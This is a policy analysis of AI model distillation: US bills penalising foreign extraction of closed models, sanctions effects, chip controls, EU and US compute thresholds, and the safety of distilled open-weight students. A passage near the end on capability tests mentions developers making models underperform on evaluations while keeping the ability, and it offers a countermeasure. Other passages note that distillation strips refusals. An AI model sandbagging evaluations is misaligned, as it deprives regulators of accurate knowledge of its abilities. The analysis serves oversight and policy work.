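The main proposal in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283). Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it on April 15, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later. In June, Huizenga filed its text as a proposed amendment to the annual defense bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). MeriTalk reported that the House passed its defense bill 219–206 on July 22. But the Huizenga amendment listed in the House Republican Cloakroom's guide to the floor votes, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, was a different one, about missile technology for Australia and Britain.

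Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a stricter version in August, the U.S. Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026).

The AI Cyber Defense Act, a House bill from October sponsored by Republican Pat Harrigan and Democrat George Whitesides, contains no penalties. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among developers of open models, as Johnson explains in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026). That definition could be the most useful part of the bill, because defining an attack is a weak point in the penalty bills.

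On November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese models in the American economy. One group of its recommendations is headed "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction". The others cover building American alternatives, finding where Chinese models are running, sharing threat information, and setting long-term rules with allies. The report also finds that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models, which penalties on false accounts wouldn't stop.

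The defense bill remained the most likely way to pass new controls in 2026. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, a sponsor of the BLADE Act, agreed to add three chip-export bills to the defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The most important, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop Nvidia from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text, so it was unclear whether the bill would include either distillation bill.

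### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, section by section

Section 2 of the bill states that training models within a provider's terms is a legitimate research method, fundamentally different from what the bill targets.

Section 3 contains the definitions, which decide who could face penalties. A "model extraction attack" means taking a closed American model's capabilities without authorization to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model." This wording is broad enough to include using the teacher as a grader. The conduct must also meet at least one of three conditions:

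- It gets around technical, contractual or other access controls, identity checks or geographic limits.
- It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials.
- It breaks terms that specifically prohibit using outputs to train or improve another model.

The bill requires only one condition to be met, so it would treat a customer in Toronto who paid full price under his own name, but broke a ban on training, as the same kind of offender as a lab with 25,000 false accounts. The penalties would apply to any foreign person who carries out an attack, wherever they are, but not to an American company that does the same. A provider could also widen the offense by rewriting its terms of service.

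The bill lets the government infer the purpose of the queries from their volume, structure, timing and concentration on particular abilities, from the coordinated use of several accounts, and from whether the queries match another model's development schedule. A university testing models would show several of these signs. Limiting the offense to people who lie about their identity, use stolen credentials, or evade technical or geographic controls would solve much of this problem and still cover most of what Anthropic has alleged.

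The same section covers "fraudulent account network providers", which are foreign entities that knowingly give people in China or another country of concern accounts that the AI provider's location rules would deny them. It exempts services that merely help people in those countries reach the internet for free expression. A reseller incorporated in Delaware would apparently fall outside the definition because it isn't foreign.

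Section 4 gives the government 180 days to identify the attackers, the resellers, and any help from foreign governments. It must also study detection methods, estimate the economic and security consequences, and prepare a strategy for working with allies. It must report to Congress within 210 days and update the report annually for three years. The bill originally gave most of these tasks to the State Department, but the committee moved them to Commerce. Commerce would also publish best practices and set up a confidential channel for reports from providers.

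Just Security hopes this assessment would show how much each lab depends on distillation. The bill doesn't explicitly require that, so Congress should amend it to require a comparison of models trained with and without the disputed outputs.

Section 4 also creates a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List", where names could stay for up to five years. The bill sets no standard of proof for the list and doesn't give companies a hearing before they are named. Commerce couldn't publish a provider's confidential information without permission, so an accused company might never see the main evidence against it.

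Section 5 sets out the penalties. The End-User Review Committee, in which Commerce and other departments decide on Entity List cases, would vote on whether to list attackers, resellers and companies at least half-owned by them. The required vote covers only conduct after the assessment is complete. If the assessment took the full 180 days, the vote would be due only 30 days later and wouldn't cover the campaigns of 2025 and 2026. The committee could still list a lab for those campaigns under existing rules. The President could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose blocking sanctions on anyone identified, including for past conduct.

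The Senate bill uses nearly the same definitions but leaves the government much less choice:

| | House bill, H.R. 8283 | Senate bill, BLADE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | The committee must vote on whether to add the attacker | Commerce must add the attacker |
| Campaigns before the assessment | Don't trigger the vote | Count |
| Blocking sanctions | The President may impose them | The President must impose them |
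| Way out | The President does nothing | The President certifies to Congress that a waiver is in the national interest |

The U.S. Senate bill would freeze the Toronto customer's assets unless the President personally intervened. This penalty is far out of proportion, and it makes the broad definition much more dangerous than it is in the House bill.

### Whether distillation undermines chip controls

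FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that favors a hard line on China, supports H.R. 8283 partly because it sees distillation as a way around the limits on AI chip exports. IAPS agrees. Opponents of chip controls can use the same claim to argue that the controls no longer work and should be dropped. The claim holds only if chip controls restrict Chinese labs, distillation replaces the computing power they lack, and the labs can't get the same help from other teacher models.

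Export controls on chips seem to restrict Chinese labs, but some banned chips still reach them. IAPS cites reports that DeepSeek trained its V4 model in China on Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips, a generation ahead of the H200 chips that the US lets China buy case by case.

Distillation replaces only some of the missing computing. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. Consider a model that uses 32 billion parameters for each token, and a cluster of 1,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

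| Stage | Tokens | Operations | Time on 1,000 chips | Time on chips one-fifth as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 15 trillion | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 83 days | 417 days |
| Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers | 400 billion | 7.7 × 10²² | 2.2 days | 11 days |

The figure of 400 billion tokens is the top of Lambert's estimate for the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns. Slower chips would delay the fine-tuning by nine days and the pre-training by almost a year. Distillation therefore saves a lab much of the experimenting and reinforcement learning needed to find good solutions, but it doesn't provide a strong base model.

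The claim's main weakness is that other teacher models are available. A Chinese lab that lost access to closed American models could switch to open ones, such as R1 or Kimi K3, and would lose only what those models can't provide.

Anthropic argued in February that distillation makes chip controls more important. In its view, the labs' rapid progress depends significantly on the outputs of American models, so that progress doesn't show that the controls have failed. Anthropic added that distilling at scale requires advanced chips.

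Nobody has measured how far Chinese progress depends on the outputs of American models. Anthropic's other point is only partly right, since collecting answers takes almost no computing and fine-tuning on them takes little. But Anthropic is right that chips still matter, because a lab needs them to build the base model, run reinforcement learning and serve customers.

Distillation weakens chip controls but does not make them useless. Tighter controls should also make the outputs of American models more valuable to Chinese labs, so a government that restricts chips further should expect more distillation attempts and prepare for them.

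### What happens the day after a designation

Suppose the Commerce Department adds a Beijing lab to the Entity List. The lab publishes its model's weights under a permissive license and rents servers in Singapore from an American cloud company, which also offers the model to its customers. A logistics firm in Denver has downloaded the weights and runs the model on its own computers.

The committee needed only reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the lab had acted against US national security or foreign policy interests. Courts have very limited power to review such decisions.

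On Wednesday, the lab's suppliers need a license to send it almost anything subject to US export rules, and Commerce often presumes that it will refuse. The requirement now covers ordinary servers and engineering software, but it changes less for the most advanced chips, which already needed a license. The lab keeps its staff, money and existing chips. It can still publish models, sell API access and download open-source software, because US export rules generally don't cover published software.

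The cloud company has to decide whether to stay in the Singapore contract. Commerce has long treated renting out computing power as a service, not an export of the computer, so the listing doesn't clearly forbid the contract. But the company can't send the lab restricted software or technical help without a license, and its lawyers would probably tell it to leave. It may keep offering the lab's model to American customers, but it should check whether any other customers are affiliates of the lab.

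The Denver firm doesn't have to do anything, because the Entity List restricts what people send to the lab. The firm can keep running and modifying the model, and it can download the next version. It should get advice before sending the lab unpublished code to fix a bug, because that could be an export. Its main risk is that customers who don't understand the rule will ask it to switch models.

Blocking sanctions would change much more. American banks would freeze any of the lab's money they held, and foreign banks that depend on dollars would probably drop the lab as a customer. The cloud company would have to end the contract, hold any of the lab's funds in a blocked account and report them to the Treasury. It couldn't pay the lab a share of its revenue.

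It would then be unclear whether the Denver firm could legally keep using the model. The sanctions would forbid dealings in property in which the lab has an interest, and a copyright that the lab licenses to its users might count. The firm could argue that IEEPA doesn't let the President restrict imports of "informational materials", an exemption that helped persuade a federal judge to block restrictions on TikTok in 2020, but whether model weights qualify is unsettled. Civil penalties don't require intent, so many firms would stop using the model rather than risk one.

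The Treasury could avoid this by issuing a general license, which permits a whole class of transactions, for weights that are already public. Just Security favors sanctions but also recommends general licenses and time to wind down contracts. But such a license might not help the largest users. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, some newer Chinese model licenses require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, and an American company couldn't negotiate one with a blocked lab unless the Treasury allowed that too.

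### Whether to escalate

The best argument for stronger penalties is that Chinese labs now gain a lot from distillation and risk very little. Just Security argues that providers can't change this on their own. It recommends starting with the Entity List, then moving to limited financial sanctions, and keeping full blocking sanctions as a last resort. It also prefers the House bill, which says the President "may" impose penalties, to automatic penalties, because the President could then offer to withhold them if a lab stops distilling.

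IAPS wants the White House to state publicly which powers it would use. One it suggests is the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which authorizes sanctions for significant theft of trade secrets. It isn't clear that distillation qualifies, so IAPS would have Congress declare that the labs identified under H.R. 8283 engaged in activity connected to such theft. That would make sanctions easier to impose, but it would also call it theft when a customer buys answers from a provider and merely breaks its terms.

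To deter a lab, a penalty has to cost more than the lab gains, after allowing for the chance that it never comes:

$$\text{chance of penalty} \times \text{cost of penalty} > \text{gain from distillation}$$

Harrigan told Johnson that a follower can "distill and steal" for 5 to 10% of what American companies spend. At 10%, a follower would save $900 million on a $1 billion development program. If it expected a 30% chance of a penalty, the penalty would have to exceed $3 billion to outweigh that saving. Harrigan's percentages are an assertion, but the calculation shows why occasional penalties may not be enough. The US government also kept DeepSeek off the Entity List for diplomatic reasons, which probably made other labs think penalties were less likely.

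Zhipu's case suggests that the Entity List is a weak deterrent. Commerce added the company in January 2025 for allegedly helping China's military modernize. Anthropic accuses it of distilling Claude after that, in the summer of 2026, and NIST called Zhipu's latest model the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber tasks. The listing may have slowed Zhipu down, but evidently didn't stop the company from distilling or publishing. A lab already on the list also has little reason to fear being listed again.

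Offering to take a company off the list if it stops isn't very persuasive either, because the committee can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. Threatening to list a company is therefore probably more effective than listing it.

Penalties on named companies also do not restrict the rest of the Chinese industry. An analysis by the Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology, cited in Just Security, found that capabilities extracted by a few labs spread to others through published methods and open weights. If the US punished the lab that ran the false accounts, that lab's competitors could keep distilling the model it had published.

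Penalties would also harm American users. The House committees found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used in the US, and that no American open-weight model competes with them on both price and performance. The committees compare this with Huawei's telecom equipment, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion program to replace. They take this as a reason to act early, but it is also a reason to build a competitive American model before penalties make the Chinese ones risky to use.

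A procurement ban would protect government systems with less burden on private users. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 already requires the Pentagon to exclude DeepSeek's models, and IAPS proposes barring all executive agencies from using models made by the companies H.R. 8283 targets, with exemptions for research and national security. But a ban would hardly reduce a lab's incentive to distill, since few Chinese labs depend on sales to American agencies.

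Defenders of open models also worry that penalties would protect the largest American companies from cheap competition. Providers of closed models supply much of the evidence, write the terms of service that help define the offense, and gain customers if Chinese open weights become legally risky. Their accusations may still be true, but these interests are a good reason not to penalize people who use published weights. The Center for Data Innovation takes a middle position. It thinks existing law is probably inadequate to deal with state-affiliated extraction on an industrial scale, but it wants H.R. 8283 changed so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research.

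Resellers look like a better first target for penalties than labs. Their use of false identities is relatively easy to prove, and no American company has built a product on their software. New resellers would replace some of them, but a higher risk of punishment should raise the price of access. The government should next add labs to the Entity List if both account records and an independent check of the model implicate them. Full blocking sanctions are hard to justify while Treasury has no general license ready for public weights.

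### China's position and the role of allies

China's government, which defends distillation as a common and neutral technique, has several ways to carry out the countermeasures it has promised. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 allows it to freeze foreigners' assets in China and forbid Chinese companies from dealing with them. The law also lets a Chinese company sue those who carry out discriminatory foreign sanctions against it, so an American cloud company with business in China could break Chinese law by obeying American sanctions. Because OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell their models in mainland China, most of the damage would fall on other industries.

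A listing over distillation could become a bargaining chip in negotiations about something else, as an expansion of the Entity List did in the trade dispute of autumn 2025. In late September Commerce extended the list to companies mostly owned by listed firms. In October China announced broad new export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The two governments then suspended both measures for a year as part of a truce.

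Beijing could also restrict the models themselves. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Beijing has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to the most advanced ones. If it did, companies could keep the weights they had already downloaded but would not get later versions.

American allies have concentrated on other risks. In 2025 Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek's app over data protection, while Australia and Taiwan barred it from government devices on security grounds. IAPS cites a British government estimate that leading Chinese open-weight models trail the American frontier by about eight months. Both the EU and the UK can sanction foreigners for cyberattacks, but querying a chatbot as a paying customer doesn't closely resemble a cyberattack, and EU sanctions also need the agreement of every member state.

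Allies have more influence over chips because Dutch and Japanese companies make much of the equipment used to produce them. Allied governments can also act against resellers in their own territory. Most countries already punish people who use stolen payment details or false identity documents, so Singapore, for example, could prosecute a reseller for fraud without accepting the American view that distillation is theft.

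## Applying compute thresholds to distilled models

Sanctions and export controls apply to companies that a government has singled out. AI safety laws apply to every developer whose model is powerful enough, so regulators need a way to identify those models. The EU, California, New York and Illinois all begin with training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Distillation makes compute a less reliable measure of a model's power because a student model can gain a lot of ability from very little compute.

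### Why laws start with compute

Legislators care about what a model can do, but ability is hard to write into a statute. A general model does thousands of things, experts disagree about which tests matter, and nobody can test a model before it exists. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, using plans it has to make anyway. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission considers compute an imperfect proxy for ability but the most suitable measure for now, partly because it reflects both model size and the amount of training data in one number.

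For most language models, the usual estimate is

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

where *P* is the number of parameters active for each token and *D* the number of training tokens, including repeats. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. A developer can also multiply its number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilization. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%.

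| Law | Threshold | What crossing it usually means | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, lower marker | 10²³ FLOP | The model is a "general-purpose" model | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, upper threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes "systemic risk" | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | The model is a "frontier model" | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | The model is a "frontier model" | January 2027 |
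| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ FLOP | The model is a "frontier model" | January 2027 |

In the EU, the provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of free and open-source models can skip most of the documentation, but not the copyright policy or the summary. Above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, every provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A provider can try to show that its model isn't among the most advanced.

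The Commission gained the power to fine violators on August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models on the EU market before August 2025, such as R1 and its students, have until August 2027 to comply.

The three state laws put most of their duties on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also requires annual independent audits from 2028. No other state had required such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

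### The compute behind a 32-billion-parameter student

A good student model can fall far below these thresholds, as DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into Qwen2.5-32B shows. Assuming DeepSeek's 800,000 samples averaged 8,000 tokens, the student trained on 6.4 billion tokens. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and generating a token takes only two operations per parameter, the same as processing one.

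| Step | Calculation | FLOP | Share of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the Qwen base | 6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 35% |
| Generating the samples with R1 | 2 × 37 billion × 6.4 billion | 4.7 × 10²⁰ | 0.005% |
| Fine-tuning the student | 6 × 32 billion × 6.4 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 0.012% |
| Total | | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 35% |

The fine-tuning used roughly 1/8,000 of the compute set as the EU's upper threshold. Each extra pass over the samples would add the same amount, which would make no practical difference. Generating the samples and training on them account for about 0.05% of the total compute, but they brought the student most of the way to R1's score in contest math. The Commission allows a 30% margin of error, which is about 600 times as large as the whole distillation.

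Whether a distilled model crosses a compute threshold depends largely on its base model. Alibaba would have had to pre-train this base model on 52 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and on 521 trillion to reach 10²⁶. R1's pre-training also falls below the EU threshold, since DeepSeek trained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Some larger students will cross the EU threshold even if the teacher's compute is not counted. For example, a lab that trains a model with 60 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens uses 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The thresholds are therefore much more likely to miss small students than very large ones such as Kimi K3.

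### What counts toward the total

| Compute | EU | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the student's base | Counts | Counts toward the model's total |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating training data that stays private | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Generating training data that is public | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
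| Training the teacher | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |

The European Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data because the AI Act's preamble lists generating such data among the activities that enhance a model. If a lab generates 100 answers and keeps the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. It can leave out the compute used to generate public synthetic data, which may be indistinguishable from other public text. The guidelines don't specifically cover a teacher model that grades the student's work. But providers should generally count all compute that contributed to a model's abilities, so the compute used for grading probably counts too.

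The exception for public data creates a small loophole. Suppose a lab spends 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on training and uses a teacher with 100 billion active parameters to generate 10 trillion tokens of the training text. Generating the text takes another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which puts the total above the EU threshold. If the lab publishes the text, that extra compute no longer counts, and the total falls back below the threshold. Publishing that much data benefits outside researchers, but it doesn't make the model less capable.

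A lab that distills a closed model doesn't know how many parameters the teacher uses, so it can only estimate the number and document its assumptions. In the Qwen example, even a tenfold error in that estimate would hardly affect the total.

The European Commission's guidelines leave unclear how compute thresholds apply to a provider's own small models. The Commission treats everything a provider develops downstream of one large pre-training run as the same model, and mentions distillation as one reason it is hard to tell models apart. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm analysis from Technology's Legal Edge, concludes that a smaller version of a general-purpose model is also a general-purpose model, however little compute the distillation took. Yet the guidelines let providers leave out the compute used to train a teacher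 model, even if they own the teacher.

One way to reconcile these rules is to ask first whether the student is a new model, and to exclude the teacher's training compute only if it is. This approach still leaves doubt about students with their own pre-training runs, such as the smaller Gemma 2 models. Providers of such models should ask the Commission's AI Office before release.

The state laws are clearer and more lenient on this point. A small model that OpenAI trains with less than 10²⁶ FLOP isn't a frontier model under their definitions, even if it was distilled entirely from a frontier model.

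### When somebody else does the fine-tuning

DeepSeek modified Alibaba's Qwen base model, so under EU rules it is a "downstream modifier". A modifier becomes the provider of the new version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, abilities or risks. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, a third of the original training compute is 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, over 900 times what the fine-tuning used. To reach that threshold, DeepSeek would have needed about 6 trillion tokens of training data, or 750 million samples of 8,000 tokens each. The 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba's largest campaign would supply only a fifth of that at the same length. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to protect people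 who adapt existing models, and says that most fine-tuning won't reach it.

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, and that model isn't classed as a systemic risk, the threshold instead drops to a third of 10²³ FLOP. A 32-billion-parameter student would reach this after training on 174 billion tokens. The modifier could therefore become a new provider solely because the original developer didn't disclose the model's compute.

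A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes. If the original model was a systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to be one too. Below the one-third threshold, perhaps no company has to document or assess what a student model learned from its teacher. The threshold is only indicative, however, so the Commission could still argue that a small amount of distillation had changed a model significantly.

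Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California's compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning. New York and Illinois use nearly the same wording. But New York's definition of a frontier developer also requires that the developer itself used, or intends to use, that much compute, so a start-up that fine-tunes another company's very large model seems to fall outside it. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that companies don't become frontier developers merely by using other companies' models through an API.

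### Whether compute is a good filter

Sara Hooker, then at Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed threshold to work. She pointed out that much smaller models, including Llama 3 8B, had outperformed Falcon 180B. By the formula above, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP to train, a fifth of Falcon's total. Better data, distillation and extra compute when the model is used can all make a model more capable with little or no increase in training compute. Hooker would prefer thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes, and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

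In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended the thresholds as a first filter for picking out models that should get closer scrutiny. They think compute shouldn't determine by itself which safety measures a developer must take. Compute works as a filter because it is measurable, developers know it in advance, and a high threshold exempts anyone who can't afford a huge training run.

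Using a compute threshold only as a first filter is a good way to address the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since closer scrutiny can clear them. It works less well for distillation, because a distilled model that falls below the threshold may never get that scrutiny.

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that student models usually lag behind their teachers. If a dangerous ability first appears in a frontier model that the law covers, regulators get some warning before smaller models acquire it. This is plausible, but the warning helps only if someone then checks the smaller models, and it may be short if the teacher is available through an API.

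The EU's definition of risk makes the problem harder because it is based on abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, a level the Commission expects to rise over time. A student model eight months behind the frontier might never meet this definition, even if it could do things that would have caused alarm two years earlier. A person's ability to cause serious harm by misusing a model depends on what that model can do, even if better models exist.

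The 10²⁵ threshold is starting to catch too many ordinary models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months, and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it despite requests from experts and EU governments. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, though, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The EU's latest amendments also keep the duty to notify the Commission when a model reaches the threshold, according to the July 2026 text in the European Commission's *Article 52*.

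Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would relieve many of those developers, but the Qwen student would then be 29 times below the threshold instead of three. Lowering the threshold enough to catch the student would also cover many models that nobody is worried about.

### Counting the teacher's compute

In the DeepSeek example, adding the teacher's training compute to the student's still leaves the student below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. R1's pre-training compute and the student's total compute add up to 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

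With a larger teacher, the rule would cover nearly every developer. If a frontier model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, any student of that model, even one trained on as little data as s1, would exceed every threshold in force. A hospital's letter-sorting model would also exceed them if the frontier model had labeled its training data. The rule could even affect developers who never query a frontier model, because the web now contains so much text that such models generated.

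A regulator could instead charge each student for its share of the teacher's output. If the same teacher generates 10¹⁵ tokens over its lifetime and the student trains on 6.4 billion of them, the student's share is

$$\frac{6.4 \times 10^{9}}{10^{15}} \times 3 \times 10^{26} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP}$$

Proportional counting adds about as much compute to a student model's total as fine-tuning it took, which is far too little to affect whether it crosses the threshold. Proportional counting therefore puts hardly any students over the threshold, while full counting puts harmless students over it along with capable ones.

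Full counting would also be easy to evade. A lab could distill an open-weight model that was itself distilled from a frontier model, then report only the open-weight model's compute. If the rule covered the whole chain, honest developers would have to trace earlier models they may not know about, and Adhikesaven and colleagues found chains of up to eight steps. Providers of closed models don't usually publish their training compute, so even a cooperative developer might not know how much to add.

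### The distillation clause that New York dropped

New York's legislature tried a different fix in the original RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). A model qualified as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it, at a compute cost of over $100 million. A model also qualified if its developer made it by "knowledge distillation" from such a model and spent more than $5 million on compute for the student.

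An amendment later removed the clause. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the entire article and does not mention distillation. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) also notes the removal.

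The clause would have covered fewer distillers than it seemed to, because the act's duties applied only to "large developers", which had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. A lab that made only distilled models, at $6 million each, would have had to make 17 of them to qualify. The clause would mainly have covered smaller models from companies that the act already regulated.

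The $5 million test was also ambiguous because it counted only the cost of "the final training run". If a chip costs $3 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, fine-tuning the Qwen student would cost about $2,600 and pre-training its base about $7.2 million. The student would therefore exceed $5 million only if the final run included somebody else's pre-training.

Several kinds of distillation fell outside the definition. It covered only supervised learning, so it excluded reinforcement learning with the teacher as a grader. The student had to be smaller than its teacher, which a regulator might struggle to prove when the teacher's size is secret. The student also had to have "similar or equivalent capabilities", so one that had copied only its teacher's programming skill might not have qualified. Models distilled from R1 were exempt because R1 was too small to be a frontier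 model.

However, the clause put little burden on harmless developers. It exempted universities doing academic research, and start-ups were unlikely to reach the $100 million spending threshold unintentionally. If a legislature removed the spending test to reach more distillers, the law would lose that protection and might cover a research project such as DR Tulu because of its indirect exposure to Claude.

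A revived clause would make the most sense for companies that already count as large frontier developers. It could require them to include their distilled models in the safety frameworks they publish. That would close the gap for small models from the biggest American labs with little burden on anyone else, but it would not affect independent distillers.

### Testing what the model can do

Capability tests measure what a model can do, which training compute only approximates. If a student model can help someone break into computer networks, it doesn't matter whether the developer used 10²² or 10²⁶ FLOP to train it. EU law already lets the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A panel of scientific experts can alert the Commission to candidates, and the Commission can add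 benchmarks to the formal criteria.

Tests should measure the abilities that could cause serious harm, such as finding and exploiting security flaws. A rule that relied on contest math instead would have ranked DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student above GPT-4o.

Such tests are expensive, and some require experts in biological weapons or hacking. If every developer had to run them, so would the thousands of people who publish small modifications of open models, and most would probably stop publishing or ignore the law. It would be more sensible for a government institute to test the strongest open-weight models itself, beginning with those that do unusually well on cheap public benchmarks or attract many users. The institute wouldn't need the developer's permission, and NIST has already assessed Zhipu's latest model in this way.

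A developer could evade the tests by making a model perform badly on them while leaving the ability in its weights. It could also leave the ability out and let users add it later through fine-tuning. Testers can reduce these problems by fine-tuning the model before they measure it. But a developer can't recall weights once it has published them, so tests of the most capable student models need to happen before release. A regulator can require this only if it knows who is about to release such a model.

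### Regulating large developers instead of models

Another approach is to regulate the company, so that a large enough developer's safety duties would cover all of its models, including small distilled ones. The state laws partly do this with their revenue test, but they still require that the company has trained a frontier model. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would set different obligations for developers of different sizes, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

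Regulating large AI developers rather than individual models avoids most of the compute calculations. A regulator doesn't have to decide whether Gemini Flash is a new model or how much of its teacher's compute to count, because Google is clearly a large AI developer. Hobbyists, academics and start-ups are not regulated.

Revenue is a poor measure of size for this purpose, though. A lab might raise $2 billion from investors and earn almost nothing for two years. A supermarket chain that fine-tunes a small model to answer customers' questions has plenty of revenue, and the law would cover it if a legislature dropped the compute test. Annual spending on AI research and computing would distinguish the two better. The state laws count affiliates' revenue together because a company could otherwise split itself up to stay below the limit.

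A rule like this can't reach a small independent distiller. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model for $2,600 and uploads the result will fall below any sensible spending threshold, and may live in another country. Regulators could require large hosting sites to report models that score unusually well on tests of dangerous abilities, which would put the work on a few companies that can afford it. A distiller could still publish elsewhere, but would reach fewer users.

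## Managing the risks of distilled models with public weights

Because compute thresholds miss most small students, somebody has to judge the capable ones individually.

### What a release adds

Publishing a model is dangerous to the extent that it lets people cause harm they couldn't have caused otherwise. An assessor needs to know five things:

- which dangerous ability the model has, such as finding and exploiting security flaws
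- how much of that ability came from a teacher
- whether the safeguards of the teacher or the base model survived
- what hardware the model needs
- what an attacker could already use instead

DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student runs on an ordinary laptop, but it is mainly good at contest math, so its release added hardly any risk. Kimi K3 is far more capable but needs a server cluster. The most worrying model would have a dangerous ability, run on cheap hardware, and be released when attackers had nothing comparable.

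The teacher model's contribution to a harm makes no difference to the victim, but it affects the remedy, because better protection of closed models can prevent only the part of the harm that came from them.

People assessing these risks often overlook what was already available. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that even without advanced models, researchers can already find many of the bugs those models find. Closed models also help attackers. In its September report, Anthropic describes suspected Russian spies and extortionists who used Claude throughout their operations, and one attacker who spent about three weeks attacking other organizations with a stolen AI key. Anthropic could disrupt these operations, but nobody can cut off access to a downloaded copy of a model.

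### Whether safeguards carry over

A closed model usually has two layers of safeguards. Its developer trains it to refuse harmful requests, and its provider screens traffic and bans accounts. A student model distilled from it can inherit only the refusals, and it sees few examples of them if the distiller collects only math and code.

Distillation can also weaken the base model's own refusals. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a student of R1 with the Llama model it was built on and found the student less safe. R1 itself was much less safe than OpenAI's o3-mini, so it was a poor teacher in this respect. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) had already shown that fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals.

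Developers can restore some of the safety that a model loses in distillation. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) used DeepSeek-R1 to write 15,000 reasoning traces that recognized harmful requests and refused them, then trained R1's distilled models on these traces. The models became safer and kept most of their reasoning ability. A distilled model can therefore learn refusals from its teacher, but the developer has to include them in the training data.

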